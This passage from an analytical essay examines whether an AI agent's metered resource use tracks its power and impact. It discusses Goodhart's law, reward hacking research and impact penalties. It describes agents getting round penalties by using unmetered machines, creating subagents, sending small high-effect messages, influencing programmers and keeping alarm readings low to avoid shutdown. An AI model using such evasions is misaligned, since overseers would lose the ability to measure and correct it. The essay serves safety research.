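At the extreme, an agent with γ at 0 cares only about the next state. Turner and colleagues point out that if rewards are random, such an agent in their eight-state building is as likely to go left as right, because either lobby could have the higher reward. The right side offers more options later, but the agent doesn't consider them.

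Bostrom's impatient agent still kept launching spacecraft, but each launch hardly interrupted its existing work. An agent that has to stop work for ten steps gives up much more.

A deadline can also make gathering resources not worthwhile, even for an agent that doesn't discount later rewards. Suppose the agent has T steps left and earns a reward of 1 per step. It collects T if it starts now, and m × (T − k) if it first spends k steps gathering resources that multiply its reward per step by m. If ten steps of gathering double its reward, gathering is worthwhile only when more than 20 steps remain. With 15 steps left, an agent that gathers first collects 10 instead of 15. With 100 left, it collects 180 instead of 100.

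These conditions mostly rule out slow acquisitions, such as building a factory. If an agent can rent a server with a single request, k is 1, and even a very impatient agent may find renting one worthwhile.

### The risk of ending up with nothing

An attempt to gain resources can also fail and leave the agent worse off. In the corridor of locked doors, an agent with enough money to open n doors had a POWER of n/(n + 1). Suppose it can try to get enough money for 99 doors, with a 10% chance of losing everything and getting a reward of 0. Its average result after trying is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89, regardless of how many doors it could open before.

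| Doors it can open now | Average result now | Average result after trying | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 33% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 9% |

An agent with one door should try to get more, but an agent with nine should stay as it is. Even unlimited extra doors wouldn't justify the second agent taking a risk above 10%, because they could raise its average result only from 0.90 to 1.

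These figures are averages over many goals, and individual agents will differ. Suppose the agent with nine doors knows what it would get in each of those rooms but knows nothing about the other 90. If the best of the nine is worth less than about 0.89, it should take the risk. This is true of about 35% of agents with random rewards, so a large minority have a reason to take the risk even when the average agent should not.

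Tarsney most wants to know how likely a superintelligent agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would have serious consequences. Calculating this requires well-supported assumptions about the agent's goals and the risks. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of the first such agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If a failed attempt only returned the agent to its nine doors, it would have no reason not to try. Similarly, an AI agent that asks for a larger budget and is refused usually keeps the budget it had, so it has no reason not to ask.

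### Resources that are not the bottleneck

Even a patient agent with a safe way to get more resources may gain nothing from them. Suppose each car needs 4 litres of paint and two hours in a drying booth. The number of cars the company can finish in a day is

the smaller of (litres of paint ÷ 4) and (booth hours ÷ 2)

With 400 litres of paint and 16 booth hours, the agent has enough paint for 100 cars but can dry only 8. Doubling the paint doesn't raise that number, while doubling the booth hours raises it to 16. Paint is a poor measure of what this agent can do because booth time limits its output.

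Money is usually a better measure because it can buy whatever is scarce, including another booth. But some bottlenecks are hard to remove with money. Levinstein and Rushing mention that an AI might start with internet access but no body or money. It might want people around to trade with, because it would need them for anything physical. More computing power would help such an agent only as far as the agent could use it to earn money or persuade people to help.

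Agents with the same goal can also need very different resources. In another of Levinstein and Rushing's examples, someone wants 100,000 followers on Twitter. They could become famous first, get rich and pay people to follow them, write scathing posts, or take over the world and force people to follow them. An agent with a talent for scathing posts needs hardly any money. Its goal alone isn't enough to predict how many resources it would use.

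Holding a resource adds little if the agent can get it whenever it wants. Turner and colleagues prove this for pairs of states where the agent can move from either one to the other in a single step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ is 0.99. So if the painting agent can rent or return a server in one step, it has almost as much POWER without the server as with it, and most of its power comes from its account with the rental company.

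An action's effect on others also depends on the surroundings. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to chop trees as fast as possible in a place with plenty of them, then caused deforestation when researchers put it in new surroundings. Felling a tree takes about as much energy in a small wood as in a large forest, but in a small wood it removes a larger share of the trees available to everyone else.

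### Agents that see other options

An agent acts on the options it knows about, which may differ from the ones an observer sees. Turner and colleagues give an example with five places, two on the left and three on the right, two of which are hard to find. If rewards are random between 0 and 1, an agent that hasn't found those two averages 2/3 by going left and 1/2 by going right. If it knew all the routes, it would average 3/4 by going right. An observer with a complete map would therefore expect the agent to go right for more power, even though going left gives it more power it can use.

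*Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) applies a broader version of this idea to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with a wide range of abilities. It argues that predictions of power-seeking often rest on the unstated assumption that an AGI's world model, its internal picture of how the world works, will be like ours. Without that assumption, it is unclear whether AGIs would seek any familiar kind of power, and they might find kinds that nobody has anticipated.

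This possibility makes it less certain that an agent will gather money and electricity. It also makes meters less reliable, because people can only measure resources they have thought of. The problem seems smaller for today's language models, which learn largely from human writing and can recognize a budget or a privileged account. It would grow if future systems learned mainly from their own experience.

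### Power that meters miss

Most meters also fail to measure some familiar kinds of power, such as information. Suppose the corridor has 99 doors and the agent has $10, enough to open one. If it knows nothing about the rooms, it picks a door at random and gets 0.50 on average. With a plan that describes every room, it can choose the best one and get 0.99 on average. Without the plan, it would need $990 to do as well. A meter that records spending shows $10 with or without the plan.

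Tarsney points out that an agent can also gain information by improving its thinking, so that it learns more from the evidence it already has. This may take computing power, which a meter could record, but the benefits can last long after the computing stops.

Access to resources can give an agent power before it uses any of them. Levinstein and Rushing imagine someone who could become king of the world but chooses not to. This person is still powerful, though less so than an actual king, who can direct resources more easily. Similarly, the painting agent with the company's bank password has power even on a day when it spends nothing.

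Trust lets an agent use other people's effort. If a hundred employees trust the painting agent and each spends an hour on something it requested in a single email, the agent gets a hundred hours of work, but its measured electricity use includes only what it took to write and send the email.

Replacing the meter with a direct measure of impact might not solve this problem. Arbital describes two AI agents that share a task, each of which would do all of it if the other stopped. Each can then judge its own impact to be almost zero, because the task would get done without it, even though together they could have a very large impact.

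### A short message with a large effect

A small input can have a large effect when an institution is ready to act on it. Suppose an AI agent that reads laboratory reports for a water company sends the duty manager a message: "Bacteria found in reservoir 3. Issue a boil-water notice." The company's rules require the manager to immediately send the notice to 200,000 households.

Suppose the agent uses one watt-hour of electricity to write and send the message, and each household then boils three litres of water a day. Boiling a litre takes about 0.1 kilowatt-hours, so the households use

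200,000 × 3 × 0.1 = 60,000 kilowatt-hours a day

That is 60 million times the energy the agent used, not counting any cafés that close or staff who work through the night. The message has a large impact even if the alarm is false. If there are bacteria in the reservoir, the message may also prevent a great deal of illness.

The agent supplies almost none of this energy. The households already have kettles, the company already has a rule and a list of phone numbers, and the manager already trusts the laboratory reports. If the agent had written "No bacteria found in reservoir 3. No action needed," it would have used about the same electricity and changed nothing. A meter on the whole town would record the energy the kettles use, but a resource penalty on the agent covers only what the agent itself uses.

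The company could reduce the effect of a false alarm by requiring a second sample before any notice goes out. A mistaken message would then lead to one more laboratory test. The agent's electricity use would stay the same, because the safeguard changes how the company responds to a message.

Other small inputs can also have large effects. Arbital's examples of high-impact mistakes include shutting down a nuclear power plant in a way that releases radioactivity, and the shutdown command could be very short. Bostrom's self-copying spacecraft need few resources at the start because the copies gather their own materials. In the water company's case, the agent is doing its job, but an agent penalized for using resources might deliberately look for small inputs with large effects.

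An agent can also use a lot of resources and have little impact. For example, it might run a data center for a month to find a larger prime number, then save the answer in a file nobody opens.

The table brings these conditions together, along with the case in which the link should be strongest.

| Condition | Expected strength of the link | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended goal, long horizon, and scarce resources that are safe to acquire | Strong | A sales agent outbids a hospital for servers |
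| Limited task, but the agent maximizes its certainty of success | Strong while spare resources last | The broom keeps fetching water |
| Limited task, and the agent stops at "good enough" | Weak, with little reason to gather more | Someone makes a sandwich from food at home |
| Strong aversion to holding power | Weak, unless the power is worth more than the aversion | The painting agent leaves the town's budget alone |
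| Short horizon or near deadline | Weak for resources that take a long time to gather | An agent with 15 steps left doesn't spend 10 of them gathering |
| Risky acquisition by an agent that already has a lot | Weak on average | An agent with nine doors refuses a 10% risk of losing everything |
| Risky acquisition by an agent that has little | Fairly strong | An agent with one door accepts the same risk |
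| Another resource is the bottleneck | Weak | Extra paint doesn't help when the drying booth is full |
| The agent sees different options from the observer | Unpredictable | An agent seeks a kind of power that nobody measures |
| Power comes from information, access or trust | Weak, with low readings despite high power | A floor plan replaces $980 of spending |
| Others are ready to act on a small input | Very weak, with low readings despite high impact | A short message makes 200,000 households boil their water |
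| Heavy use with results that nobody acts on | Very weak, with high readings despite low impact | A data center finds a prime number that nobody looks at |

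## What happens to the link once resource use is penalized

Penalizing resource use can make low resource use a less reliable sign of low impact. Sending a message takes few resources, and few messages have an effect as large as making 200,000 households boil their water. An agent that ignored resource use when choosing its plans would seldom send such a message, so an observer could treat low resource use as a fairly good sign of low impact. A penalized agent searches for plans that use few resources, and this search can lead it to such a message even though few plans include one.

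### A hundred plans

Suppose an agent has a hundred plans that all do its task equally well. They use 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 units of energy. Each plan's impact equals the number of units it uses, except that the plan that uses 1 unit has an impact of 100.

Across these plans, the variance of the costs is 833.25, the variance of the impacts is 832.27, and their covariance is 784.25. The correlation between cost and impact is therefore

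784.25 / √(833.25 × 832.27) ≈ 0.94

On a graph, the plans would form a straight line with one stray point. Now the designer adds a penalty, so the agent scores each plan as

u − μ × cost

Every plan has the same u, so the plan that uses the fewest resources scores highest whenever μ is above zero. That plan has an impact of 100, and no choice of μ prevents the agent from carrying it out. Without a penalty, an agent that picked at random would have an average impact of about 51.5 and a 2% chance of the worst result, an impact of 100. The penalty makes that result certain and nearly doubles the average impact.

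Testing might not reveal the problem if the agent hasn't yet thought of the plan that uses the fewest resources. Among the other 99 plans, the correlation is exactly 1, and the penalty leads the agent to the plan with an impact of 2. The penalty seems to work perfectly until a more capable version of the agent thinks of the missing plan. Arbital warns that a more capable AI has more options, some of which may count as low-impact in ways nobody foresaw. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly distinguishes an error that is small on tested examples from one that is small for every policy the agent could adopt.

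### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen, all of which can affect a resource penalty.

The mildest variant is *regressional*. Suppose a plan's energy reading is its impact plus a random error, and that impact and error are normally distributed with the same spread. A plan with a reading 20 units below average then has an expected impact only 10 units below average, because error typically accounts for the other 10. A penalty still reduces impact, but by only half the drop in the reading. Manheim and Garrabrant consider some gap unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this variant the easiest to deal with, since a designer can allow for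 the expected error.

The hundred plans illustrate the *extremal* variant, in which a relationship that holds for ordinary cases breaks down at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. This variant is harder to anticipate because data about ordinary plans may not show it.

In the *causal* variant, changing the measure doesn't change the thing people care about. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both longer and better, but choosing answers for their length produces longer ones that are no better. Similarly, ambitious plans tend to use more energy and have more impact. If the agent runs an equally ambitious plan on more efficient machines, its energy use falls but its impact doesn't.

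The *adversarial* variant involves someone with goals of their own. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant model such an incentive by adding the regulator's measure to the agent's original goal. A resource penalty has the same form, since the agent still wants whatever u rewards and now also wants its measured resource use to be low.

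The damage from this depends on how large the gaps between the measure and the goal can be, and how often large ones occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the harmful form is more likely when the gaps have a long tail, meaning very large ones aren't rare enough to ignore. The water company's message suggests that the gap between an agent's energy use and its impact can be enormous.

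### Correlation in trained agents

The same thing happens in experiments with learning agents. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) compared the rewards agents received with the rewards their designers cared about. Agents pursued the rewards they received at the expense of the intended ones, even in the three of four environments where the two had a clear positive correlation.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this pattern to define reward hacking. A stand-in reward has to correlate with the true one under some ordinary way of behaving, called the base policy. It is hackable if optimizing it leads to a worse true result than the base policy does. For instance, the designer of a traffic controller might reward average speed because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. In all four realistic settings studied in the paper,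 including traffic control and blood glucose regulation, the correlation broke down under optimization and the true result fell below that of the base policy. The hundred plans also fit this definition if the base policy is to pick a plan at random.

In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), a research agent had to build a hierarchy of groups and scored higher when the members of each group were more alike. It raised its score by making more and smaller groups, until many of the groups at the deepest levels had only one member and the hierarchy was unusable. The researchers then limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability, but no run met all three of their criteria.

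*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that if an agent can adopt any policy, including ones that choose partly at random, almost no measure can guarantee that a better score never means a worse true result. The only exceptions are measures that just rescale the true reward and cases where either the measure or the true reward is constant. Even a high correlation between the two therefore can't provide the guarantee. A penalty may still work in practice, because a real agent might never find the policies that cause trouble.

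### Why instrumental convergence predicts the problem

Instrumental convergence gives a specific reason, beyond Goodhart's law, to expect resource use to track power less closely once it is penalized. Power is useful for the agent's task with or without a penalty. The penalty only discourages forms of power that involve measured resource use, so the agent has a reason to hold power in other forms. These could include information, control over other people's resources, or a successor system whose resource use nobody attributes to the agent.

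Suppose an agent can use ten units of computing. Each unit takes 1 point of time and effort on its own metered machines, or 3 points on someone else's. Without a penalty, the agent uses its own machines, and the meter correctly shows ten units. The designer then adds a penalty of 2.5 points per metered unit, which raises the total for the agent's own machines from 10 points to 35. The total for someone else's machines is still 30.

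| Value of the computing to the agent | Without the penalty | With the penalty | Meter reading with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Uses its own machines | Goes without | 0 |
| 40 | Uses its own machines | Uses someone else's | 0 |

The meter was accurate before the penalty, but afterwards its readings no longer distinguish the two agents. The agent that has less use for computing cuts back, while the one that has more use for it switches to computing the meter doesn't record. If instrumental convergence is strong, a resource penalty should therefore be hard to enforce.

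According to Arbital, if an impact penalty would rule out an agent's best plan, the next best may be a similar plan whose impact goes uncounted because of a loophole in the definition of impact. Arbital adds that an agent planning across several tasks might try to influence its programmers to give it tasks with smaller penalties.

This argument depends on the agent caring enough about its goal to look for substitutes. According to *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals would favor gathering resources and might circumvent constraints, but whether capable systems are like that depends on how people design them and what tasks they set. An agent with a small, bounded task may respond to the penalty by using fewer resources, but it also had less reason to gather them to begin with.

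### What a penalty does well

A penalty still works well against waste. In the *Fantasia* example, where the broom starts out 99.9% sure and each precaution halves its remaining doubt, the sixth precaution adds about 0.0016 percentage points to its confidence and the seventh about 0.0008. A penalty of 0.001 percentage points per precaution therefore stops the broom after six. The penalty can be this small because the gains it must outweigh are small.

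The penalty also rules out plans that can't work without a lot of measured resources. Minsky's machine can't turn a planet into computers on a small energy budget, however clever it is. Many other ambitious plans need at least some metered electricity or money, so the penalty makes them less attractive even if they also rely on things that aren't metered. In the example above, the agent that switched machines needed three times as much effort.

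Resource use is also easy to audit. Two people who read the same electricity meter get the same number, and a company can compare its agent's records with the supplier's bill. A penalty based on the agent's own estimate of its impact is more vulnerable. Naiff and Goel point out that the agent has an incentive to change its model of the world so that it believes its impact is low. Changing its beliefs won't change a meter reading, as long as the agent can't tamper with the meter.

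### When low use implies low impact

For a penalty to limit impact, the relationship has to hold for every plan the agent could carry out, not just for most of them. Let C be a plan's measured cost and I its impact. The designer needs two numbers, k and ε, such that for every available plan

I ≤ k × C + ε

A plan that uses at most c units of resources then has an impact of at most k × c + ε. For 99 of the hundred plans, this holds with k = 1 and ε = 0. To include the plan that uses the least without changing k, the designer has to raise ε to 99. The formula then gives no protection, because it allows a plan that uses 1 unit to have an impact of 100.

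Keeping both numbers small requires several things to be true:

- The meter covers everything the agent draws on, including other people's work and the consumption of any system it sets up.
- Nothing within the agent's reach turns a small input into a large effect.
- The agent can't alter the readings.
- The total covers every copy of the agent over the whole period that matters, since many cheap actions can add up to a large impact.

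A designer might be able to check all this for a painting robot in a closed workshop with a fixed supply of paint and no network connection. For an agent with an email account, the second condition is very hard to meet, because the effect of a message depends on whoever reads it.

The designer could also correct the measure whenever someone discovers an exception. Adding 99 units to the measured resource use of the plan that uses the least, out of the hundred, would lead the agent to choose the plan with an impact of 2. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) studies such corrections and proves that, in its setting, the repaired reward isn't hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. But the designer can't correct the measure until someone notices the exception, which may happen only after the agent has acted on it.

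### A warning or an outside limit

People can use the same meter without making its reading part of the agent's goal, for example by treating a high reading as a warning. Suppose the agent picks one of the hundred plans at random, and an alarm sounds if the plan's reading is above 90 units. The alarm catches 10 of the 11 plans with an impact above 90 and never sounds for a harmless one. If the designer had penalized the reading instead, the agent would have carried out the plan with the lowest reading, and the alarm would not have sounded.

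The overseers can then investigate before deciding what to do. If they find that a large bill came from drying cars in a heated booth, they can let the work continue. Arbital suggests using impact measures similarly, to flag a plan's largest effects so that the operators can ask about them.

A warning can gradually become a penalty, though. If the overseers shut down every agent that sets off the alarm, an agent that expects this has a reason to keep its readings low. Developers who keep retraining or replacing the agents that set it off will also end up with agents that don't, even if no agent was trying to avoid the alarm.

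The other option is a limit that something outside the agent enforces, such as a bank that refuses payments above a certain amount. Plans that need more than the limit become impossible, whatever the agent's goal. Among the plans that remain, the agent has no special reason to prefer the one that uses the fewest resources. The table compares these uses for the hundred plans, assuming that the agent picks at random unless it has a reason not to.

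| Use of the meter | Average impact | Chance of an impact of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 2% |
| Penalty of any size | 100 | 100% |
| Overseers stop every plan above 90 | 46.6 | 1% |
| Limit of 50 | 27.5 | 2% |
| Limit of 14 | 14.6 | 7% |
| Limit of 5 | 22.8 | 20% |

A limit of 14 gives the lowest average. Below that, the dangerous plan makes up so much of what remains that tightening the limit raises the average.

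Laidlaw and colleagues have a more general result about staying close to ordinary behavior. If an agent optimizes a stand-in reward minus a penalty for departing from the base policy, they can prove a lower limit on how much the true result improves. The departure penalty has to be larger when the correlation is weaker. They measure the departure with a quantity called chi-squared divergence. For an agent that picks at random among the cheapest n of the hundred plans, it is

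100/n − 1

This is 1 for a limit of 50, about 6 for a limit of 14, and 99 for an agent that always picks the cheapest plan. The method also outperformed the usual alternative in the paper's experiments, but it needs a base policy that people already find acceptable, such as the way paint shops normally work.

An outside limit still leaves the plan with an impact of 100 available to an agent that has some other reason to want it. An agent that needs more than the limit allows also has the same reason as a penalized one to look for resources elsewhere. A limit that leaves ample room for the job reduces this pressure but rules out fewer plans.

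### Penalizing changes in attainable utility

The attainable-utility penalty counts changes in how well the agent could achieve a set of auxiliary goals, so it can register power that takes almost no resources to acquire. If the agent obtains a floor plan of the 99 rooms in the corridor, its resource use hardly changes, but it can now do much better at any goal that depends on finding the right room. The penalty would count that gain as long as at least one auxiliary goal was of this kind.

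*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis on the method, reports success in worlds far simpler than a company's computer network. The most complex are based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules create elaborate patterns. The penalty is also much harder to audit than an electricity bill.

The penalty's best-known weakness is that it measures only what the agent itself could do. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows that an agent can sometimes avoid the penalty by creating a system that it doesn't fully control, because the new system's abilities don't count as the agent's own. More generally, an agent can keep its measured ability low by restricting its own future choices while still getting the result it wants.

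This mostly undermines penalties for gaining ability. It affects penalties for losing ability less, because another system's abilities don't make up for what the agent has lost unless the agent can still direct that system. But Naiff and Goel note that penalizing only losses lets the agent become more powerful, and a powerful enough agent could change the world drastically while keeping all its options.

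In the online discussion of the subagent problem, one commenter concluded that a robust measure would have to include details of the environment. Another replied that simple measures already work in complex environments. The experiments give the reply only limited support, because they don't test an agent capable of looking for such loopholes.

Designers needn't rely on this penalty alone. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes a version of it one of five ranked parts of an agent's objective, alongside deferring to people, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth and doing a bounded task. Adding a resource penalty could also help, since each penalty covers some forms of power that the other misses. But a successor system could escape both if its electricity is metered separately and its abilities don't count as the agent's own.

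Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of facts about the world is less vulnerable to this problem, because it counts changes made by either the agent or its successor. But someone has to decide which facts belong on the list, and a resource meter was attractive mainly because it avoided that kind of decision.
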